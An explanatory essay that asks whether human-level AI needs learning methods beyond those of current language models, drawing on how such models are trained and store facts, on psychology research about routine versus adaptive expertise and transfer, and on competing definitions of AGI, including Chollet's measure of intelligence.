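# Whether Human-Level AI Requires Learning Methods Beyond Those of Current Language Models

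## How language models learn, and the argument for a new method

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. Repeating this process produces answers, essays and computer programs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way, and each holds more facts than any person does.

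Some prominent researchers nevertheless doubt that the methods behind these systems can produce human-level AI, meaning AI that can do, and learn to do, the range of mental work that people can. Transformer's news article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* covers these doubters and the companies they have founded. It quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). LeCun's new company has raised over $1 billion to try something else. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach human-level AI with some innovation, but that there is roughly a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

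### The stages of training

Everything a model retains from training sits in its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly the units of the network influence one another. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and they start out random. *Pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage, adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next token across a huge corpus of web pages, books and code. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

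J(θ) = E [ Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

where θ stands for the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and E for the average over texts in the corpus. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. A model that gave the true next token a probability of one half loses about 0.7 on that token; at one in a hundred it loses about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent works out which way to nudge every weight so that the total would have been slightly higher. Nobody enters facts by hand. A model that has stored the capital of Texas simply loses less on sentences about Texas, so training tends to store it.

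Pretraining produces a *base model*, which is fluent and broadly informed but not yet suited to any particular job. Leading developers now follow it with *midtraining*, a run of perhaps 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text, rich in mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage instils habits, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, that later training can strengthen. It cites an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen models but failed entirely on Meta's Llama models, whose earlier training lacked this kind of text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised one Nemotron model's score from 60.7 to 64.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, with identical fine-tuning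 afterwards.

This fine-tuning is called *supervised fine-tuning*. The model still predicts text, but now trains on a much smaller set of demonstrations that pair requests with good responses. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as mostly bringing out abilities the base model already has and shaping how it responds.

Up to this point the model has only imitated text, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts at tasks. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code that has to pass tests. The model writes several attempts at a task, the checker scores them, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. Training now maximises the average reward over texts that the model itself produces. The model can therefore learn a method that appears in no training document,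 provided it happens to try the method and the method works. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for choosing this approach, which is that an unambiguous check for every prompt removes the need for a second network to estimate rewards, whose noise could swamp the training signal. Transformer credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, although the bulk of what models know still comes from pretraining.

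### What changes after release

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. Every user of a released model runs the same weights, and conversations don't change them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, contrasts this with sleep. In his account, as Potkalitsky reports it in *Understanding AI in 2026*, people build up a record of the day's events and the brain distils it into its own weights overnight, a step that language models lack.

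Only the *context window*, the text that the model can take into account at one time, varies from one use to the next. It holds the user's request, any documents, and the reasoning and notes the model has written so far. Developers typically extend it to between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens (about the length of one or two novels) during midtraining, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

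A model can pick up a task from this text alone. If the window contains ten sentences of an invented code with their translations, a capable model will often translate an eleventh. This is called *in-context learning*, and it doesn't change the model's weights. People disagree about how much learning it involves. François Chollet, a long-standing critic of the idea that bigger models are enough, argues in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that the model only retrieves and reapplies small text-processing programs it memorised in training, and that it cannot do a task when none of those programs fits.

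An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, software executes it and puts the result into the context window, and the model writes the next command. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, writes that coding agents became reliable enough for daily use in November 2025. Several agents can share a job. Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, describes making a set of charts through an "orchestrator" agent that started other agents, instructed them and relayed their results. Because a long project outgrows the context window, agents may write their findings to a file and read it later, sometimes in a new session. These notes serve as a kind of memory, but they are stored as text and do not change the model's weights.

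### One fact, from the training text to an answer

How well a language model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared the frequency of facts in the training data of OLMo, an open model, with how well the model recalled them. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. The model is therefore much more likely to recall that Austin is the capital of Texas, which appears very often in the data, than a fact about an obscure town.

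How a model stores facts in its weights is easier to observe when the model is small. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. They tested it on phrasings it had not seen for the person in question, so it could not answer by repeating a memorised sentence. The model quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. For a long time afterwards, it did no better than it could have done using those general statistics alone, and this plateau lasted longer when there were more people. The model began to link particular facts to particular names only after the plateau.

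During the stall, the network was developing the mechanism it uses to look things up. Much of that mechanism is *attention*, which carries information from one position in the text to another. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the stall, the stall disappeared.

A trained language model recalls a fact in several steps, according to an account that Zucchet and colleagues piece together from earlier research. Given the prompt "The capital of Texas is", an early attention layer combines the tokens of the name into one internal representation. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, use that representation like a database key to retrieve what the weights store about Texas, and add this information to it. A late attention layer then selects the item that fits the word "capital" and carries it to the end of the prompt,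 where "Austin" becomes the most probable next token. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that Qwen-based models store facts more in attention layers than in feed-forward layers.

A language model can use a fact it has learned as a step towards answering a different question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. One internal representation linked Dallas to Texas, and a separate one linked Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with California's, the answer changed to Sacramento. If the model had only memorised the question and its answer, the swap would not have had this effect.

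Text in the context window sometimes contradicts what is stored in a model's weights, for example when a document names London as the capital of Poland. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on such conflicts. Larger models tended to keep the memorised answer, as did models in general when the fact was frequent, though model families varied a lot. Models can also give wrong answers about facts they never stored. In the experiment with invented people, the model began making confident wrong guesses about people who were not in its training text at the same time as it began correctly recalling those who were. Further training on new people quickly damaged what it had stored about the earlier ones.

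### Three questions that define a learning paradigm

A *learning paradigm* is a method of learning, characterised by what signal the system learns from, when it learns, and what form the learned knowledge takes. In current models, these features differ from one learning process to another.

| Process | Signal | When | Form of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | The next token in a text | Before release | Weights |
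| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations of good responses | Before release | Weights |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Automatic checks on the model's own attempts | Before release | Weights |
| In-context learning | Examples, explanations and results in the context window | During use | Temporary activity in the network |
| An agent's notes | The agent's record of its own work | During use | Text that the model has to reread |

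Each proposed alternative differs from current language models in at least one aspect of how it learns or stores knowledge. For example, one kind of model keeps updating its weights after deployment, and a system that searches for programs stores its knowledge as explicit code.

This definition is awkward for the whole debate. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards itself changed the training signal, from matching text to succeeding at tasks, yet most people now count it among current methods. Someone who predicts that human-level AI needs a new paradigm could be right by this definition even if laboratories reach it by adding one more training stage to their existing models.

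### The argument in four premises

Critics put their case in many ways. Most versions share this skeleton:

1. Reciting knowledge, or producing it in roughly the form and setting in which one learned it, differs from using it flexibly: choosing, adapting, combining and extending it in unfamiliar situations.
2. Human-level AI needs flexible use, including in fields that are new to the learner.
3. Current methods do not supply flexible use.
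4. Extending current methods, with larger models, more data, more reinforcement learning or longer context windows, will not supply it either.

Therefore human-level AI needs a new learning paradigm.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but the premises need very different kinds of evidence. Showing that recitation and flexible use are separate abilities requires learners that can do one but not the other. *Deep Learning with Python* gives an example. For some months after its release, ChatGPT said that ten kilos of steel weighed the same as one kilo of feathers. A trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the web, and the model gave the answer to that question instead. Karpathy makes the same distinction when he says, in a remark Potkalitsky also quotes, that what a model compresses in pretraining is mostly "memory work instead of cognitive work".

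Whether human-level AI needs flexible use depends partly on how people work and learn, which can be studied, and partly on the standard chosen for "human-level". A very large stock of rehearsed skills might cover most of today's office tasks, but it would not obviously cover a job that nobody has done before.

The claim that current methods fall short is the most directly testable, using problems that cannot have been in the model's training data, but the results also go out of date fastest. Chollet claims that language models have no ability at all to recombine what they know to solve a new problem. The Dallas experiment already counts against that, since the model combined two separately stored facts, though this is a very small example of recombination. Andrew Ng makes a more moderate claim in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He observes that laboratories improve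 models piecemeal, by gathering data for one niche or building practice environments for a narrow set of tasks, whereas a typical person generalises more widely from far less text and practice. This is a criticism of models' sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and it could apply even to a model that combines facts perfectly well.

The claim that extensions will fail too is a forecast. It has to be supported by trends or by an argument that some mechanism cannot work in principle, and trends can be hard to interpret. Chollet's ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. Chollet reports that between 2019 and 2025 base models grew about 50,000-fold and went from 0% to around 10% on the original puzzles, where people easily exceed 95%. That is good evidence that size alone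 was not enough. But in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% when OpenAI spent over $20,000 per puzzle on computing. Chollet treats o3 as a break with the old approach. A defender of current methods could equally call it an extension of them, in which case the result counts against the forecast. Ng accepts much of the criticism but still rejects the forecast, because he expects piecemeal improvement to keep driving rapid progress even without a breakthrough.

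The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones that prompted most of these criticisms. In testing before its release in November, Claude Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it also controls robots on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. The models do less well at ordinary professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covers an earlier round that included Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in which the models did better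 on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones that require judgement.

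## The difference between reciting knowledge and using it as an expert

The distinction in the first premise is much older than AI. In *The Aims of Education*, an address he first gave to English mathematics teachers in 1916, Whitehead (1929) warned against "inert ideas", which a pupil takes in but which are never "utilised, or tested, or thrown into fresh combinations". His example was the quadratic equation. A class can learn the method from a textbook and solve every equation the teacher sets, yet not know what the method is for. The pupils may have misunderstood nothing, but they only ever reproduce what they know. Whitehead thought that examinations encouraged this by rewarding students who learn the likely questions by heart.

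Whitehead rejected teachers' traditional defence that school sharpens the mind first and the pupil uses it later. "You cannot postpone its life until you have sharpened it," he wrote of the mind. Developers of language models mostly follow this order of training first and use later, although reinforcement learning has models use some of their knowledge during training.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) that no number of facts is enough to make someone skilled. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises and can recite them all but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or may not see how it applies to the position on the board.

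Ryle argued that giving the bad player a further piece of knowledge, about when each maxim applies, would not solve the problem. He used a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. Suppose a pupil accepts that the shop closes on Sundays and that today is Sunday, but does not see that the shop is closed. The teacher adds that if those two statements are true, then the shop is closed. The pupil accepts this too but is still stuck, because he now has three statements to draw a conclusion from. A fourth statement connecting the three would leave him in the same position. Drawing a conclusion is something he has to do, and Ryle held that to know a rule of inference is to be able to use it. The reverse case also occurs, since people who have never heard of formal logic can argue well.

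Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how is a separate kind of knowledge, and Snowdon questions whether it is in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. Ryle's argument would count against a machine that was only a list of sentences, but a language model's weights also contain the machinery that looks facts up and combines them. The argument doesn't rule out that training on text produces know-how. It applies more directly to the notes that agents write for themselves, because a note recording a lesson is another maxim, and it helps only if the model applies it at the right moment.

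### Routine and adaptive experts

People who are good at something may differ in how well they can adapt their skill to new conditions. In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1984), the psychologists Hatano and Inagaki described amateur gardeners who grow flowers in a greenhouse that controls temperature and humidity automatically. By following the instructions hundreds of times, they become quick and reliable without learning what the plant needs or what is in the fertiliser. Hatano and Inagaki called people like this *routine experts*. Their skill works as long as the materials and conditions stay the same.

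An *adaptive expert* also understands why the procedure works. According to Hatano and Inagaki, signs of this include being able to explain the principle, tell which variations on the procedure would be acceptable, or change the procedure when the constraints change. A farmer who has watched crops through many different seasons can cope with strange weather or a plant disease, and may invent a new method.

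Routine expertise is more useful than its name suggests. Hatano and Inagaki reported that after-school abacus lessons made third-grade children faster and more accurate at sums on paper, but did not improve their understanding of why carrying and borrowing work. Top abacus experts, who calculate on an imagined abacus, could repeat a series of 15 digits forwards or backwards, but their memory for letters and names of fruit was ordinary. Someone who tested them only on digits might have concluded that they had a remarkable memory in general.

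Hatano and Inagaki suspected, on what they admitted was scanty evidence, that variation helps learners become adaptive experts rather than routine ones, and that rewards get in the way. In one of their experiments, college students translated a letter from English into Japanese. Those who expected an evaluation spent longer with the dictionary but did less to spell out passages that called for inference. The analogy to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is loose, so the experiment doesn't show that such training must produce routine experts, even though it trains for little else but reward. Students play safe because they fear a bad mark, whereas the training algorithm has the model try many different solutions to a task, and a developer can vary the tasks as much as they like.

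### How novices and experts sort physics problems

The best-known evidence on what experts do differently comes from Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*. They asked eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to group 24 problems from a physics textbook by how they would solve them. The participants had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the answers first.

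The undergraduates and the PhD students both sorted the problems into between eight and nine piles on average, and both made nearly the same piles when asked to sort again, but the contents of the two groups' piles differed a great deal. All eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems by the physical law used to solve them. Six of the eight paired two problems that look nothing alike but can both be solved using conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer over the first sort, at about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates. Chi and colleagues suggest that they needed the extra time to look beyond the objects in each problem and identify the principle.

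To test this reading, the researchers wrote 20 new problems that varied the objects and the laws separately. Two were identical except for the question at the end. One undergraduate labelled a pile "Always a block of some mass hanging down", and it mixed problems about forces with problems about energy. He also put two problems under conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy, although the solution depended on momentum. A physics professor's piles matched the intended laws for every problem but one.

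In a further study, two experts and two novices each had three minutes to say everything they could about inclined-plane problems. One novice named many quantities, including the angle, the mass and height of the block, and the coefficients of friction. Chi and colleagues then rewrote each person's statements as if–then rules. The experts' rules ended in methods of solution, such as using conservation of energy if the plane is smooth. The novices' rules ended at best in a search for another quantity, and several of this novice's rules had an "if" but no "then", which comes close to showing inert knowledge.

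These later studies involved only a handful of people. Wolf (2012) writes in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* that the sorting result has prompted many follow-ups and is now standard, but the difference between experts and novices is less clear-cut than the original study suggests. Mason and Singh tested three whole classes in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* and got results that contrast with the original ones. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that experts judged similarity mainly by principle, but did clearly worse when misleading surface features were present.

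### How often people fail to carry knowledge over

Research on *transfer*, or applying knowledge learned in one setting to another, shows how easily people leave relevant knowledge unused. In a classic test, the radiation problem, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

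In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had people read a story before trying to solve the radiation problem. In the story, which has the same solution, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, a textbook chapter, reports that in this line of work about 10% of people solved the radiation problem unaided, 30% solved it after reading the story, and between 75% and 92% solved it when also given a hint to use the story. In a replication reported in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt found that without the hint, people who had read the story did no better than people who had not.

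The hint contained no new information about rays or fortresses. Most of those who failed without it already had what they needed in memory and could adapt it to the tumour, but had not noticed that it was relevant. This supports the first premise more strongly than the physics studies do, because the experts in those studies also knew more physics than the novices.

The same result suggests that people do not normally transfer knowledge flexibly. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) summarise earlier studies in which novices in statistics or programming often used one example problem as a guide to another, but seldom did so spontaneously when the two came from different fields and looked different. A language model that misses a distant analogy until somebody points it out does what most people did in these experiments. It is fairer to compare the model with an expert working inside a field, or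 with people who face the same problem under the same conditions.

### A ladder of tests

A series of increasingly difficult tasks on one piece of knowledge can help show whether a model recites or uses that knowledge. Asking whether the model "understands" it is less informative because the word is too vague. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is a convenient example because it is short and nearly every statistics course includes it.

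1. *State it.* For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

   P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

   where P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and P(H | E) the probability after it. Recitation is enough for this.

2. *Solve a standard problem.* A disease affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has the disease with probability 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9%. Textbooks print this exercise constantly with slightly different numbers, so a learner can succeed by filling in a memorised template.

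3. *Solve a disguised problem.* An archive holds 2,000 letters, of which 40 are forgeries. Three quarters of the forgeries are on blue paper, as are 5% of the genuine letters. What is the chance that a letter on blue paper is a forgery? The answer is 30 / (30 + 98), or about 23%. The question still asks for a probability, but the familiar story about a medical test has gone.

4. *Notice unprompted that it applies.* A manager asks for help in drafting dismissal letters to all the employees whom a new program has flagged for fraud. The program catches 95% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of honest staff. Nobody has asked about probability. A good assistant would ask how common fraud is before drafting anything. If one employee in 1,000 commits it, about 21 of every 22 people flagged are honest.

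5. *Adapt it when an assumption fails.* The patient from the medical example takes the test again, and it is positive again. Applying the theorem twice gives a probability of about 50%, on the assumption that the errors in the two tests are independent. But suppose that all the false alarms come from a harmless protein in some people's blood. The same healthy people will then test positive every time, and the probability stays below 10%. To get this right, the solver has to replace the chance that a healthy person tests positive with the chance that a healthy person *who has already tested positive once* does so again, and make the matching change for people who are ill.

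6. *Extend it.* The theorem takes for granted that one knows whether E happened. Suppose that the test strip has faded, and that a nurse who examines it is only 70% sure it is positive. One solution is to weight the two possible results, as 0.7 × P(H | E) + 0.3 × P(H | not E), which comes to about 6.5%. A learner who knew only the theorem and worked this out would have gone beyond what anyone had taught it.

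The novices in the physics study had trouble recognizing familiar problems in disguise, and the readers of the fortress story had trouble noticing that it was relevant. A routine expert should excel at standard problems but falter when an assumption fails, while an adaptive expert should be able to adjust. The ladder does not include explanation, which Hatano and Inagaki treat as a sign of understanding. A farmer's explanation is reasonable evidence of understanding, but the web is full of explanations of Bayes' theorem, and a language model may be reciting one of them.

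A task's place on the ladder depends on what the learner has already seen. The weighting in the last example is called Jeffrey's rule, and a model that had read about it could produce it from memory. Even a discovery can be recited once it is in the training data. A tester therefore has to write new problems or know what the model trained on. Comparing scores on the same problem with and without a hint, as Gick and Holyoak did, also helps distinguish a failure to notice relevant knowledge from a failure to apply it.

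### A giant lookup table and two students

A thought experiment in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) suggests that a machine could handle every level of the ladder, including the archive, the fraud program and the faded strip, by recitation alone. Block started from a behavioural definition of intelligence as a disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He then described a machine that has this disposition but is plainly not intelligent. In a conversation of limited length, there are only finitely many possible remarks and finitely many sensible replies to each, so programmers could in principle write out every sensible conversation in advance. The machine finds an entry that matches the conversation so far and types out the next line.

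Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, contrary to Ryle, who located intelligence in the performance. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's example machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

If Block is right, passing the tests on the ladder can never strictly prove that a system is not reciting. In practice, this is less of a worry because the table would have to be so large. Even if a conversation were only 100 words long and each word had only ten sensible successors, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model with hundreds of billions of weights cannot be such a table, so if it handles a vast range of conversations it has never seen, it must be using regularities among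 them. It could still work like a table for a small and popular part of that range, which is where most exam questions come from.

Block's programmers had to judge every reply in advance, so the table could contain an extension of Bayes' theorem only if one of them had recognised it as a sensible thing to say. It was therefore the programmers who used knowledge flexibly, before anyone switched the machine on.

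In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the proof techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for about 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, "but even more", because developers collect every contest problem there is and then generate extra ones. This would help to explain why a model that excels on hard tests can fix a bug by introducing a second one, then fix the second by bringing back the first, a behaviour he finds baffling.

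Both students would score well on the contest, but a high score after 100 hours of practice is strong evidence of some general ability that will show up elsewhere, while the same score after 10,000 hours is much weaker evidence. It isn't evidence against such ability, though. The student who practised more may be just as talented, and nothing in the story implies that the extra 9,900 hours made them narrower.

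Patel asked what the other student had been doing before the 100 hours began. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", a quality he remembers in a fellow undergraduate. Patel suggested that pretraining might itself amount to the 10,000 hours of practice, which the model gets without extra training because the material is already in its pretraining text. Sutskever did not think pretraining has a human counterpart. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply. The example therefore conflates how much practice a learner needs with how widely the resulting skill applies. A model could need enormous amounts of practice and still end up with a widely applicable skill.

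### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A sceptic about the first premise can accept every experiment so far and still deny that recitation and flexible use are different in kind. On this view, experts simply have more to recall and have it better organised. Chi and colleagues cite chess research that traces experts' superior memory for positions to a large store of familiar patterns. They also tested a fourth-year physics student who fell between the novices and the experts. He sorted problems partly by law, but then split the force problems according to whether they involved pulleys, springs or inclined planes. If people pass through stages like this, there may be no sharp boundary between recitation and flexible use, and flexibility may just be recall that is broad enough.

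Ryle would reply that a fool might have all the expert's knowledge and still not know how to use it. This objection works if the knowledge is a store of statements, but it is weaker if the knowledge is a store of patterns linked to actions, like the experts' rules about inclined planes.

A better reply is to look at what the learner has stored. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries. Memorizing the table up to 99 × 99 brings the total to 9,801 and makes the learner look far more capable, but they still can't work out 101 × 7. Someone who knows long multiplication can solve problems beyond either table using only the products of single digits and a rule for carrying. The physics experts' categories work in a similar way, since "conservation of energy" covers problems whose objects the expert has never met and "blocks on inclined planes" does not. The two kinds of learner may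 get equal scores on familiar problems, but their scores diverge as the problems become less like those they have seen. A tester can measure this difference without deciding what intelligence is.

Defenders of current methods can accept this reply and use it to argue that a learner that starts by memorising could arrive at general methods through more of the same training. The method for multiplication takes up less space than the table, so limited room in a network favours the method. The small model that Zucchet and colleagues trained on facts about invented people did something like this when it developed its lookup mechanism.

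On balance, the first premise holds as a claim about performance. The hint experiments show that a person can have knowledge and fail to use it, and the physics studies show that experts organise problems in a way that carries over to unfamiliar ones. The evidence does not show that reciting knowledge and using it require different methods of learning. Chi and colleagues observed that physics students gradually depend less on the objects in a problem as they learn, and nobody supposes that these students switch to a new method of learning along the way. Critics who want the first premise to support the fourth have to show that language models stop making similar progress, or that each further step requires far more practice for them than for a person.

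## What a human-level standard asks of a learning method

The second premise is that human-level AI needs flexible use of knowledge, including in fields that are new to the learner. Whether that is true depends on what counts as human-level. Most companies and researchers call roughly this goal *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), and they define it in two quite different ways. Some list tasks or abilities and count how many a system has mastered. Others ask how well the system learns new skills. A driving examiner takes the first approach, passing anyone who can park, merge and stop, however many lessons they needed. Someone choosing which pupil to train on a lorry next month would take the second, because the number of lessons each pupil needed suggests how quickly they will learn to drive one.

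### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's charter, which Willison quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't depend on how a system acquired its skills. A model that had practised every common office task but couldn't learn anything new would qualify if those tasks made up most of the work people pay for.

The definition requires only "most" work, so if 60% of paid work consisted of tasks that thousands of people had already done and written about, a system could meet it without doing any of the other 40%. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that the definition also contains a value judgement about which work is economically valuable. When machines do a job cheaply, people tend to move to jobs that machines can't do yet, so a system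 trained once on the jobs of 2026 would gradually stop meeting the definition.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Both could be right, because Walsh was talking about all human cognitive capabilities, whereas OpenAI's charter is about paid work.

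A third position defines AGI by generality alone, without requiring any particular level of performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He concludes that AGI arrived with language, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. This is a reasonable use of the word "general", but it doesn't help determine what human-level AI requires.

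### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more demanding list. It requires AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The list is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results by looking at which scores rise and fall together. It has ten broad abilities, each worth ten points.

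| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are out of date, so their totals are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The zeros for storage are more interesting because they follow from how developers build the models. The test items are everyday ones, such as a question about the name of someone met yesterday or a request to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed this week. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one session to the next, so it can answer only if software puts the earlier material back into the context window.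 Hendrycks and colleagues call this workaround a "capability contortion", in which strong working memory compensates for missing long-term memory. They expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

Critics of the scoring think it treats this gap too lightly. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries other averages, including the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. GPT-5's four working-memory scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8, but their geometric mean is 1.9, even with a tiny number replacing the zero, which would otherwise make the result zero. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree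 with the critics. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

One item on the list, worth a single point, also tests learning. It asks the test-taker to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from being told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 also scored zero on this item. But a system could fail both this item and everything under storage and still score 89%.

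The storage tests may be too easy, because a system that only records its experience and looks it up later might earn most of the ten points. The essay *Continual Learning* separates keeping a record of experience from learning from it. A household robot that can look up which plants it watered last week has a memory, but it is learning only if it gets better at looking after plants.

Someone can accept this standard and still reject the critics' conclusion. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which shares a co-author with the definition, sorts the advances that might close the gaps by size. A paradigm shift is as large as the pretrained Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, while a "standard breakthrough" is as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except storage, which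 they think probably needs only a standard breakthrough.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet thinks that lists of skills measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that a developer can "buy" any level of skill at a known task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. What counts is how efficiently a system turns knowledge and practice into new skill. For each task, his measure is roughly

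skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over the courses of practice the learner might go through, and then over tasks, with more weight on the tasks that people care about.

*Skill* is the average score, in new situations, of the program the learner has produced by the end of practice. Chollet defines the other quantities by the lengths of computer programs. S is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and H(S) is its length. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S from X as input, so it measures how much of the solution is missing from X.

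*Prior knowledge* is the share of the solution that the learner has before it starts:

P = [H(S) − H(S | L₀)] / H(S)

where L₀ is the learner at the outset. It is 0 for a learner that knows nothing useful and 1 for one that already contains the answer. Irrelevant knowledge costs almost nothing, so a model doesn't lose marks for knowing Portuguese when it learns chess.

*Experience* is the useful information that the learner meets in practice:

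E = (1 / H(S)) Σₜ [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, dₜ)]

where Lₜ is the learner at step t and dₜ is what it sees at that step. A lesson that the learner has already absorbed adds nothing. A slow learner who needs the same lesson ten times pays for it each time, because it is still news.

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that practice leaves open:

G = H(S | R, L₀) / H(S)

where R is the simplest program that would have performed perfectly during practice. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. The next point is −0.1, its label is "true", and the rule gets it wrong. A learner that had kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, at the price of a longer program. Had the next point been 0.3, the simple rule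 would have worked, and the task would have called for no generalisation.

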